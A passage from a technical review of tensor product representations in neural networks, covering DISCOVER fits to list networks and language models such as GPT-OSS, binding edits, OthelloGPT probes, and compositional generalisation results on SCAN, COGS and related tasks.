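The TP-Transformer mostly avoids the objection because it learns its own roles and needs no trees, but its gains on mathematics were small. Smolensky and colleagues conceded in 2022 that the gains from such networks were "clearly still short of those expected from full compositional abilities". They blamed this partly on the later layers, whose design doesn't encourage them to process fillers and roles separately. The tree machine's design does, and it has both the largest gains on tasks that fit its operations and the largest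 losses on other tasks.

None of these experiments approaches the scale of a current language model. The nearest is a test in which Park and colleagues added their competition module to networks trained on Wikipedia articles. These networks use linear attention, a simplified form that computes

(Σᵢ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ) q

where the vectors v, k and q are called values, keys and queries. This is a TPR with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and the query unbinds it. As in any TPR, the recovered values are noisy when a text has more words than the keys have dimensions. The module lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 37.5 to 37.2 in one network and from 36.7 to 36.3 in another.

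In 2026, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz built tensor product structure into an attention layer, but they too tested it on simple shapes. The same year, McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor product formulas to seven ordinary language models, the largest with 27 billion weights, about 550 times as many as the TP-Transformer. If those models already have much of this structure, designers who build it in have to show that doing so adds something training doesn't provide.

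## Tensor product structure in ordinary trained networks

McCoy and colleagues test for tensor product structure in networks that were not designed to have it, using a method they call DISCOVER. An analyst proposes fillers and roles for the network's inputs and fits a linearly transformed TPR, W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, to the vectors the network produces. The analyst then replaces the network's vectors with the fitted ones. If the rest of the network still gives the right answers, the fitted vectors contain the information it needs.

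### A network that reverses lists

The running example is a network that reverses lists of one to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its first half, the encoder, reads the letters one at a time and ends with a vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, receives only that vector and writes out the reversed list. The vector therefore has to encode which letters were in the list and their order. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every test list correctly.

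They applied DISCOVER in four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme. The fillers are the letters, and the scheme gives each letter a role.
2. Give every letter and every role a vector of 20 numbers. For each list, multiply each letter's vector by its role's vector and add the products, which makes a 20 × 20 grid. W turns the grid's 400 numbers into 64, and b shifts the result.
3. Adjust the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the fitted vectors as close as possible to the encoder's vectors, measured by squared error.
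4. Feed the fitted vectors for new lists into the original decoder, without further training, and count the lists it reverses perfectly.

They compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
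| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder reversed at least 99.98% of the lists in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, and left-to-right roles did badly. These last two schemes differ only because the lists vary in length. If all lists were the same length, the schemes would be identical except for the names of the roles. The reversing network has to output the last letter first, and that letter has the same role in every list under right-to-left roles, while its role under left-to-right roles depends on the list's length.

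The bag-of-words scheme fails because all the letters share one role vector r:

f_Q ⊗ r + f_M ⊗ r + f_Z ⊗ r = (f_Q + f_M + f_Z) ⊗ r

The sum in brackets is the same for any order of the letters. The decoder therefore receives the same vector for all 720 orders of six different letters and can decode at most one of them correctly.

The other schemes can fail too, because the formula is restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the vectors for four lists must satisfy

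QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

and a network could reverse lists perfectly without obeying any such equation. Nor does a scheme succeed just by having more adjustable numbers. There are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 bidirectional ones, yet the neighbour roles did worse.

### Earlier results with the method

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced the method under the name Tensor Product Decomposition Network. They trained one type of recurrent network on four tasks with lists of digits. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends of the list. The table gives the share of lists that the decoder handled correctly when it received fitted vectors:

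| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The architecture is the same in every row, so the task determined which roles the network used. When the researchers paired encoders and decoders of different types, the decoder mostly determined which role scheme fitted best. No scheme fitted the networks that read and wrote lists in both directions, but those networks copied only 83% of lists correctly.

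They also fitted tensor product representations to four networks trained on English sentences, and here a bag of words did almost as well as any structured scheme on most tests. The clearest exception was a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On that test, for two networks that build up a sentence along its parse tree, tree roles preserved 67% and 76% of a classifier's answers, against 49% and 58% for a bag of words. They suggested that sentence networks like these learned little structure because their training tasks hardly required it.

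Soulos and several of the same researchers extended the method in 2020 so that it learned its own role scheme instead of taking one from the analyst. They applied it to recurrent networks trained on SCAN commands and introduced a way to edit single bindings, which the 2026 work uses extensively.

### Letter lists and seven language models

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues repeated the list experiments with four architectures: a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a standard transformer and an altered transformer. A standard transformer keeps a vector for each letter, so each vector may need to hold only one binding. In the altered transformer, the decoder could read only one vector, so the encoder had to pack the whole list into it. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and task. The exception was the altered transformer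 on reversal, which averaged 0.973.

Bidirectional roles can't fit much worse than the two simpler positional schemes, because a fit can give "first of four" and "first of six" the same vector and so reproduce left-to-right roles. A good bidirectional fit is therefore evidence of some positional code, but it doesn't show that the network records distances from both ends.

A language model has a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at every layer, so the researchers had to choose which one to fit. They chose the full stop at the end of a sentence or list, because its vector can depend on all the preceding text. For each of seven open models, they trained a separate decoder, a small transformer, to reconstruct that text from the full stop's vector. The decoders reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. They usually got every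 word right in over 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and in over 50% of sentences with more varied structure.

Fitted vectors with suitable roles worked about as well as real ones or better. For simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstruction. For the varied sentences, bidirectional word positions did much better than grammatical positions, even after the researchers retrained the decoder to output a parse. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order.

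These fits don't show how the model encodes each binding. The simple sentences use 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and each filler vector has 100 numbers, so all the fillers can be linearly independent. As explained earlier, the formula can then reproduce an additive factorisation in which "spy" as subject and "spy" as object are unrelated. The experiment also can't show that the language models use the structure, because the researchers added the decoder.

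### GPT-OSS on six tasks

To test whether a model relies on the structure, McCoy and colleagues fed fitted vectors back into GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They fitted a separate formula for each of 25 layers and replaced the vectors for every token that varied between inputs, leaving the fixed instructions unchanged. The model evaluated expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, chose the conclusion that follows from two premises, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive voice, in the present tense or as questions.

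In the role scheme that worked best, each token's vector holds bindings for the token itself and for all the tokens before it. Each role names two positions: that of the bound token and that of the token whose vector stores the binding. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" with the role "subject noun, stored at the verb". The vector at "poet" also contains "spy", with the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun". The roles come from the task, so in Python programs they include positions such as "second letter of the list x".

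This scheme did best on all six tasks and came within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own accuracy, with the largest gap on arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the vectors evidently combine information from several tokens. On the three language tasks, bidirectional word positions were almost as good as grammatical ones.

The researchers scored whether the answer was correct, not whether it matched GPT-OSS's own answer. GPT-OSS alone gets only 76% of the logic problems right, so a fit with the same score could make different mistakes.

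The fitted code isn't fully strict. The passive task has 1,130 roles, each represented by a vector of only 50 numbers, so the full set is far from linearly independent. The few dozen roles that occur together in one vector could still be independent, which is enough for exact unbinding if it is known which token the vector belongs to.

### Changing one binding

If a network's vector is a sum of bindings, subtracting one and adding another should change the network's answer accordingly. For the list networks, the edit has the form

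real(Q M Z) − W(f_Z ⊗ r_third) + W(f_U ⊗ r_third) ≈ real(Q M U)

where "real" marks the network's own vectors. The edit changes all the numbers in the vector slightly, because it doesn't assume that any one number stands for Z. It worked almost every time on the list networks whose encoders produce a single vector.

In GPT-OSS, a word's bindings recur in the vectors of all later tokens, so an edit has to change every one of them at every layer. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended new answer in 90.3% of cases on average. Some changed a filler and others moved a filler to a new role:

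| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Change one element of a Python list | 0.99 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause | 0.958 |

For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Nearly all the edits in the table are above the average, so some of the others must do much worse.

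Editing only the word's own vector worked nearly as well for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word and to spread information about its position over later words. The model has no built-in position vectors that an edit could swap, because it handles position inside the attention calculation.

An edit that moves an adjective might merely shift it three places to the right without respecting the grammar. To check this, the researchers compared two edits:

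- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place. If only word order mattered, the vector computed for one edit should also work on the other sentence. Across eight such comparisons, matched edits succeeded at least 94% of the time. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 succeeded at most 7% of the time, and the other four, all with relative clauses, succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time. Grammatical position therefore matters, but word order probably contributes in those four cases.

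### Withholding bindings from the fit

None of this rules out a degenerate fit, in which the formula looks up an unrelated vector for every binding. Edits would still succeed, since they would only need to swap one stored vector for another. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without some of the bindings. For the list networks, for instance, no list in the fitting data had C in third place. The formula still has a vector for C, from lists with C elsewhere, and a vector for "third", from lists with other letters there. Multiplying the two gives a prediction for C-in-third, which is right only if the network encodes that binding in the same way as the others.

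They compared the results with a generous estimate of the accuracy possible without a shared code. The estimate assumes that the decoder identifies every letter in a test list but can place only those whose bindings appeared in the fitting data. If *n* bindings are unfamiliar, it must guess among the *n*! ways of arranging the remaining letters, so it is right 1/*n*! of the time: 50% for two unfamiliar bindings, 17% for three, 4% for four and 0.8% for five. With one unfamiliar binding the estimate is 100%, because only one place is left, so the test is informative only with two or more.

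When more bindings were withheld, the fits performed well above this baseline for every combination of list network and task except the standard transformer on interleaving. They also performed well above it for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, apart from some first layers, and for GPT-OSS on five of the six tasks.

The researchers checked the reasoning on two encoders whose structure they knew. One computed exact TPRs and the other added up an unrelated random vector for each binding, and both supported nearly perfect copying of lists. DISCOVER fitted both well when the fitting data included every binding. When the researchers withheld some bindings, DISCOVER generalised for the TPR encoder but failed completely for the other encoder.

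This success often depended on adding a penalty to the fitting for each dimension that the filler and role vectors use. With fewer dimensions, more of the word vectors are weighted sums of others, which is necessary for the formula to predict an unseen binding. For one layer of Llama 3.1, with five bindings withheld at once, accuracy was 0.00 without the penalty and 0.90 with it. The penalty can't create the regularity, because accuracy is measured on bindings left out of the fitting. But a fit without the penalty can miss the regularity completely, so failure on this test is weaker evidence than success.

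Arithmetic is the exception. In the search for the best penalty, with two numbers withheld, accuracy rose from 0.08 to only 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The small vocabulary may be the cause. Withholding three of the ten digits from a position leaves seven from which to learn how that position encodes numbers, whereas the sentence tasks have dozens of nouns. Or GPT-OSS may encode the same digit differently depending on its place in the calculation. Until someone separates these explanations, the accurate fits and edits for arithmetic support a sum of bindings, but not a shared code for each digit across positions.

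When the test succeeds, it shows that relations between words carry over from one role to another, but not that "spy" has similar vectors as subject and as object. The researchers withheld bindings only from the fit, and the networks had trained on them, so the test does not show whether a network can encode a binding that was missing from its training.

### Fitted vectors that work better than real ones

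For the varied sentences, the separate decoder often reconstructed more text from fitted vectors than from the real vectors it was trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it got 96% of sentences right from fitted vectors and 71% from real ones.

McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors only approximately realise a tensor product structure. On their account, the decoder learned to rely on that structure and makes mistakes where the vectors depart from it, while the fitted tensor product representation realises it exactly. They take this as support for Smolensky's limitivism.

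However, the decoder's advantage could also come from information that the real vectors lack. The formula computes its vector from the actual words and their positions. If the real vector has lost the ninth word in some sentences, the fitted one still includes it, at a strength averaged over all sentences. The researchers also note that a successful fit can contain more information than the network does. On this reading, the real vectors are missing some bindings, rather than having all of them slightly wrong.

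The symbols might also be exact but mixed with other content. A full stop's vector probably helps the model predict the next sentence, so it may carry information about the topic or tone. Fitting by squared error averages out whatever the bindings can't express. This makes the fitted vectors easier for a small decoder to read, even if the later layers of GPT-OSS could separate the two kinds of content. When GPT-OSS received fitted vectors on the six tasks, its accuracy stayed close to its usual level, even on the logic problems, where it had plenty of room to improve. This supports the idea that the decoder has trouble reading the real vectors, although the tasks and tokens are different and the model may get logic problems wrong for other reasons.

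Training larger decoders on more sentences would help to distinguish these readings. A rise in accuracy on real vectors towards 96% would indicate that the information was present, while a plateau near 71% would indicate that the model had lost it. McCoy and colleagues had already found a similar improvement in their 2018 work, where classifiers sometimes did better on fitted vectors than on the original ones. Those sentence networks encoded little structure, so a cleaner vector can help even when its structure is weak.

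The researchers also cite the 90.3% accuracy of the edits as a sign that the symbols are approximate, but errors in the fit could produce the same shortfall. For example, the researchers used one role scheme for all 25 layers, though they acknowledge that different layers probably encode different information.

### Deriving other methods from the same formula

If the vectors in a language model are close to TPRs, the TPR formula should also explain why other techniques for analysing such models work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) derives four techniques from the formula and builds a version of each from a fitted TPR.

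*Analogies.* Researchers have long known that differences between vectors can encode relations, as with "king" and "queen". For lists of numbers, the equivalent is

(2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) ≈ (2 5 7)

The lists (3 5 0) and (3 1 0) differ only in their second number, so in a TPR the difference between their vectors is W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_second). Adding this difference to the vector for (2 1 7) gives the vector for (2 5 7). Analogies built from the fitted TPR were at least as accurate as those built from the networks' own vectors.

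A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies a network's vector by a set of weights to predict something, such as the subject of the sentence. A probe can also be derived from a tensor product representation instead of trained. The derived probe reverses the linear map W, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with the filler vectors. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one set of weights. The derived probes were about as accurate as trained ones and failed at the same positions.

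Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The derived autoencoder has one feature for each binding and reproduced, on average, 96% of the variation in the vectors.

In activation patching, an experimenter copies a vector from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and sees whether the output changes. Zhang and McCoy replaced the copied vector with one computed by exchanging a single binding. In three language models, the effects correlated with those of real patching at 0.9998 or higher. Patching has an effect mainly at the subject in early layers and at the last token in later ones, so the many places where neither method has much effect probably raise the correlation.

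The derivations show that one formula is enough for all four methods, but the methods don't require tensor products. In the analogy, the terms would still cancel if the vector for 5 in second place were unrelated to the vector for 5 in any other place. The autoencoder and the patching don't need these vectors to be related either. An additive factorisation therefore explains these results equally well. Zhang and McCoy address this with a small experiment in which the fit generalised to withheld bindings.

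They also report how much of the variation in the vectors the fit explains, which can be low even when the answers are correct. The figure was over 90% for three models built to produce sentence vectors, but for three language models they report only that it was at least 60%. The sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, so the vectors could differ only because of three words. If the fit had enough dimensions, whatever it missed must depend on which words occur together, which a sum of separate bindings can't express. The missed variation isn't random, since the model computes the same vector every time it processes a given sentence. The 96% for autoencoders isn't comparable, because an autoencoder receives the real vector as input and the fit receives only the words.

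### Reading a game board as a tensor product

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reads structure out of a network's vectors, whereas DISCOVER predicts the vectors from a structure. It studies OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello, which is played on a board of 64 squares. The network receives only lists of moves, but earlier researchers found that linear probes could read the whole board from its vectors. They used 192 probe directions, one for each combination of square and state (own piece, opponent's piece or empty).

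Lee and colleagues replaced these with a probe whose roles are vectors for the squares and whose fillers are vectors for the states. It maps the network's 512 activations to a matrix B and scores each square-state pair as rᵀBf, where r is the square's vector and f is the state's. With 52-dimensional square vectors and two-dimensional state vectors, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many weights as the separate probes. The tensor products of its square and state vectors, mapped back to the network's activation space, gave directions very similar to the 192 that the earlier method finds independently.

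With square vectors of 64 numbers, the new probe only rewrites the old ones, because every square can have its own dimension. The evidence for shared structure therefore comes from the smaller version. To check whether any compression would do as well, Lee and colleagues applied a standard matrix approximation to the old probes. With the same number of weights, it reached only 85%. The comparison somewhat favours their probe, since they trained it to classify squares, while the approximation only minimises the error in the weights.

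The square vectors provide better evidence. Nothing in the probe specifies which squares are adjacent, yet about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. Distance in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the vectors. Distance still explained 24% when Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on random codes for the same board positions, so the rules of the game account for only part of the pattern. Using the probe to change a piece in the network's vector also changed the predicted legal moves to match the edited board almost perfectly. Separate linear probes did this equally well, so the edits are better evidence for what the network represents than for the factorised form of the representation. Lee and colleagues explicitly don't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate subspaces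 for squares and states.

### Roles chosen by hand, on simple inputs

The probe works only if the analyst already knows that squares and states are the relevant parts. DISCOVER, as McCoy and colleagues use it in 2026, has the same requirement. They wrote the role schemes for GPT-OSS from their knowledge of each task, and some are elaborate, with 3,771 roles for the Python task. In five of the six tasks, the best scheme had more roles than its nearest competitor, which gives a fit more freedom. On the logic problems the best scheme had fewer, 1,772 against 1,956, so the number of roles doesn't fully explain which scheme fits best. Soulos and colleagues' learned roles would reduce the dependence on the analyst's choice, but nobody has yet shown that they work for a large language model.

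The inputs were also unusually regular. Small grammars generated the sentences, every word was a single token, and in the three rewriting tasks no noun, verb or adjective appeared twice in a sentence. In the withheld-binding tests, all the sentences for a task followed one template, so a word's grammatical position always matched its place in the sentence. This prevented the fit from learning about a withheld binding through a different role at the same place, but it also means the tests can't show whether the shared code belongs to "subject" or to "second word". A fixed list of roles may be a much worse description of ordinary text, which has idioms, ambiguous phrases and words split into several tokens.

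Finally, the fits describe the finished vectors but not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a bird's feather without studying how feathers grow. Standard networks usually have no operation that multiplies a filler vector by a role vector, so they must produce these sums another way. Attention is a plausible candidate because it can copy information from one token to another with weights that depend on both. Identifying the mechanism would also help predict what happens when a word appears in a position where the network has never processed it, since a fit can only describe vectors the network has already produced.

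## Generalisation to novel combinations without built-in structure

To test how an ordinary network handles a new combination, researchers have to leave that combination out of the training data. Ordinary networks did badly on two well-known tests of this kind, SCAN and COGS, and the results became a standard argument for building in structure.

### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, the set of commands on which Soulos and colleagues later tried their sparse tree machine. A small grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes a left turn and a jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. The table gives the best average accuracy on each test:

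| Test | Kind of novelty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of commands | Novel sets of seen bindings | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | Depends on the role scheme | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in longer commands, after training on it alone | Novel binding | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in longer commands, after training on it alone | Novel binding | 1.2% |

The random test is easy because all the parts are familiar. Even when training covered only 2% of the commands, it included every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", about eight times each on average. A network trained on 4% of the commands got 93% of the rest right.

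In the "jump" test, training included the bare command "jump" and all the longer commands with "walk", "run" and "look". "Jump twice" is a novel binding because training never combined "jump" with "twice". "Turn left twice" is novel for the same reason, but the left-turn action occurred throughout the training outputs, for instance in the answer to "walk left". The jump action occurred only in the answer to the bare command.

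The networks' internal vectors reflect the difference. The vector for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the vector for "look", while the closest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Adding longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

Whether the length test involves novel bindings depends on how an analyst defines the roles. If the role of an action is its distance from the start of the output, every action after the 22nd is a novel binding. If the roles are positions in the grammar of the command, the test mostly consists of new pairings of familiar phrases. Some of the errors came from ending the output too early, since accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni forced the best network to continue to the correct length.

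*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to English and tests whether networks can translate sentences into logical forms. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the output must represent a hedgehog, a cake and an eating event, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The test covers 21 kinds of gap in the training data. Eighteen are lexical and require novel bindings, because they put a known word into a construction where it never occurred in training. For example, "hedgehog" may appear as an object after a single training sentence with "hedgehog" as the subject.

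The other three are structural. In one, a phrase such as "the cake on the table" is the subject, although modified nouns occurred only as objects in training. In the other two, clauses or phrases nest more deeply than the two levels in training. Deeper nesting creates positions that no word occupied before, but if the analyst builds each role out of steps such as "left child", as Legendre and colleagues did, every step is familiar.

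Transformers and LSTMs got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of the sentences with gaps. Accuracy on the structural cases was zero or close to it. A transformer with five times as many weights did no better. Raising the number of training sentences for each rare word from one to 100 helped only on the lexical cases, which resembles the effect of the extra "jump" commands.

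Some researchers concluded that networks need the right structure from the start. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better scores on "jump" from a network that processes syntax and semantics separately. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) also concludes that built-in structure is necessary. It gives less weight to the lexical cases of COGS, which it describes as learning to fill fixed templates.

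SCAN and COGS are imperfect tests of generalisation. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that incidental details of the logical forms strongly affect scores on COGS. Rewriting the forms without changing their meaning, for example by removing redundant symbols, made the same models do much better on the structural cases. Some of the near-zero scores were therefore due more to the required notation than to an inability to combine phrases.

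### What raised the scores

Plain networks generalised better when their training changed. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) found that simple tricks improve the systematic generalisation of ordinary transformers. In 2017, Lake and Baroni had suggested training a network on many learning problems with similar rules, so that it would learn to generalise and not just to solve one problem. Their 2023 study in *Nature* did this with a standard transformer. Words have new meanings in each practice problem, so memorising what "jump" means does not help, and the network has to work out new combinations from a few examples.

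According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), this approach, called meta-learning, raises transformers' accuracy above 70% on the hardest tests in SCAN and COGS. Other methods score close to perfect, but they add artificial training data or change the architecture in ways that have not been shown to work beyond these tests. Meta-learning leaves the architecture alone and puts the structure into the sequence of training problems, but a designer still has to know which rules the problems should share.

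Large language models also do far better than the networks of 2017, at least when they are large enough. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested models from 2024 with examples of SCAN in the prompt. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 rose from 25% with 8 billion weights to 68% with 70 billion and 84% with 405 billion, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 93%. *ORDER* (2026) attributes such success to pre-training, since text from the internet already illustrates the rules of SCAN. Neither "jump twice" nor "hedgehog" as an object is a novel binding for these models. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims about novel bindings may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves, because nobody can check what a pre-trained model's training data contained.

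Pre-training has not made SCAN easy for smaller models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two open models further on each benchmark. They compared supervised training, in which a model imitates correct answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The table gives percentages correct, and for reinforcement learning it shows the better of two reward schemes:

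| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforced | Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 |

On longer outputs, billions of weights and training on a great deal of text gave almost no improvement over the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni got from a network with one layer of 50 units. On "turn left", both models scored below the small networks' 90.3%. That comparison favours the small networks, because Lake and Baroni picked the best of 180 configurations for each test.

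An overall COGS score of 81% to 84% could come from a model that handles known words in new places but fails on new structures. A model that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or 86%. The networks of 2020 showed the same pattern in a weaker form.

Structure can also be built outside the network. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes language models on their own as still unreliable at solving new problems composed of familiar ones. It studies harnesses, the programs that decide what text a model receives at each step. The most successful harness in the study keeps a long document out of the model's input. Instead, the model writes code that splits the document and passes the pieces to fresh copies of the model.

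After reinforcement learning on short tasks only, the model with a harness could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without a harness improved less. Each copy of the model receives a short text of a familiar kind, so the network doesn't have to deal with most of the novelty. The experiments tested new lengths and new subject matter, but they don't show whether a network can represent a novel binding, which the harness makes less necessary.

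### Plain networks with enough tasks

The strongest evidence that plain networks can generalise to new combinations comes from artificial tasks whose parts the researchers control completely. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used a family of tasks that they call the hyperteacher. It has *M* modules, each a matrix of weights Θₘ. A task picks up to *K* of them, multiplies each by a strength *z* between 0.5 and 1, and adds them up to form the weights of a small network. The correct output for an input x is

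y = Ω ReLU(Σₘ zₘ Θₘ x)

where Ω is a fixed matrix shared by all tasks, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network in training is an ordinary feedforward network. It receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce y. The researchers withheld most of the possible tasks and tested on those.

Generalisation improved as the family of tasks grew and as the network got larger. The best networks predicted almost perfectly even when training left out 99.9% of the tasks. It wasn't obvious that size would help, because a larger network could also have memorised more of its training tasks. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Vegner and colleagues had suggested a similar sign of systematic learning, that the data required should grow in line with the number of concepts rather than the number of their combinations.

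How the task was described to the network made little difference. Redhardt and colleagues tried a plain list of strengths, an instruction in words, worked examples and several scrambled codes. With enough capacity, the network reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on withheld tasks with all six descriptions.

In networks that succeeded, a linear decoder could read the modules and their strengths from the hidden layers, even when the task description was scrambled so that a linear decoder couldn't read them from the input. Networks that failed had often lost this information in their deeper layers, even if they had received it as a plain list. Success was also correlated with decodability, though less strongly, in four image generators given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes, wearing a Hawaiian shirt. Differences in how well a decoder could identify the parts accounted for 49% to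 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a suitable network need not be large. To reproduce any hyperteacher with an error of at most ε, a ReLU network needs a number of neurons of the order of

1/√ε + *M*

For a fixed error, the count grows linearly with the number of modules, whereas the number of tasks to memorise grows roughly as *M* to the power *K*. This theorem shows only that good weights exist. Whether training is guaranteed to find them is an open question, although Redhardt and colleagues point to evidence that training favours simple solutions.

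Success also depends on which tasks are in the training set. Every module must appear in some training task, and no group of modules may always appear separately from the rest. To see why the second condition matters, suppose modules A and C each appear in training only on their own. In one hyperteacher, both feed the same hidden unit. In another, each feeds its own unit, and the two units have equal output weights. The two hyperteachers give identical answers for A alone and for C alone.

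For an input where A contributes 2 and C contributes −1, a shared unit gives 2 − 1 = 1 on the combined task. Separate units give 2 + 0 = 2, because ReLU turns the −1 into 0. No amount of data on A alone and C alone can determine which answer is right.

In binding terms, the modules are the roles and their strengths are the fillers, so the withheld tasks are novel sets of seen bindings. The modules are summed, so their order doesn't matter, and no task in the family corresponds to swapping "cats" and "dogs". These results therefore don't show that a plain network can handle a familiar filler in a role it has never filled.

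### More images of the same combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained image classifiers from scratch to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Each property has *n* values, and each value occurs in training with only *k* values of the other property. They tested the classifiers on the remaining pairs, which are again novel sets of seen bindings.

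When each property had three values, and each value was paired with two values of the other property in training, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairs, but their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen ones. This happened even when training was stopped at the point that gave the best test results, which favours the networks. Accuracy usually fell much less for one property than for the other.

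Uselis and colleagues increased the number of training images fourfold without adding new pairs of property values, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on unseen pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs did improve with more varied training data, when each property had more values or each value was paired with more values of the other property. Once training included over 75% of the pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs was above 90% on most of the image sets.

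The networks' internal vectors changed as training covered more of the pairs. When training covered under 10% of them, a classifier trained on the networks' features could not identify the properties reliably. At around 25%, a classifier trained on examples of all the pairs could identify the properties perfectly, but the original network still made many errors on pairs it had not seen. The vector for an image came close to a sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape only when coverage was high.

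Uselis and colleagues prove that, with exact sums of this sort, two partners per value are enough, provided that the vectors for individual values are otherwise independent. Suppose that training includes red circles, blue circles and blue triangles but no red triangles. Then

red triangle = red circle − blue circle + blue triangle

because the contributions of blue and of circle cancel. Like Zhang and McCoy's analogies, this rule requires no tensor product, and it gives no help with a colour in a role that no colour has ever filled.

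### Why both results can be right

The experiment with four times as many images used only one partner per value. If every red object is a square and every blue object a circle, a network can infer the shape from the colour and be right about every training image. It will then be wrong about the shape of every red circle. The training data contains no counterexample, and more images of red squares can't provide one. This violates Redhardt and colleagues' second condition, because each colour occurs only with its own shape and no two colour-shape pairs share a value.

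"More data" also means different things in the two studies. Redhardt and colleagues added new tasks, which brought new combinations. Uselis and colleagues added images that repeated old combinations. When they added new combinations, their networks improved, as Redhardt and colleagues' networks did.

Withholding 99.9% of the tasks can still leave every pair of modules in the training set. There are 906,192 ways to choose six modules out of 32, so if training includes a random 0.1% of these, that is about 900 tasks. Each module then occurs in about 170 of them, and each pair of modules occurs together in about 27. The test tasks are therefore new combinations of six modules, made up of pairs that the network has already seen. Uselis and colleagues instead withheld the pairs themselves, so they tested a network on parts it had never seen together.

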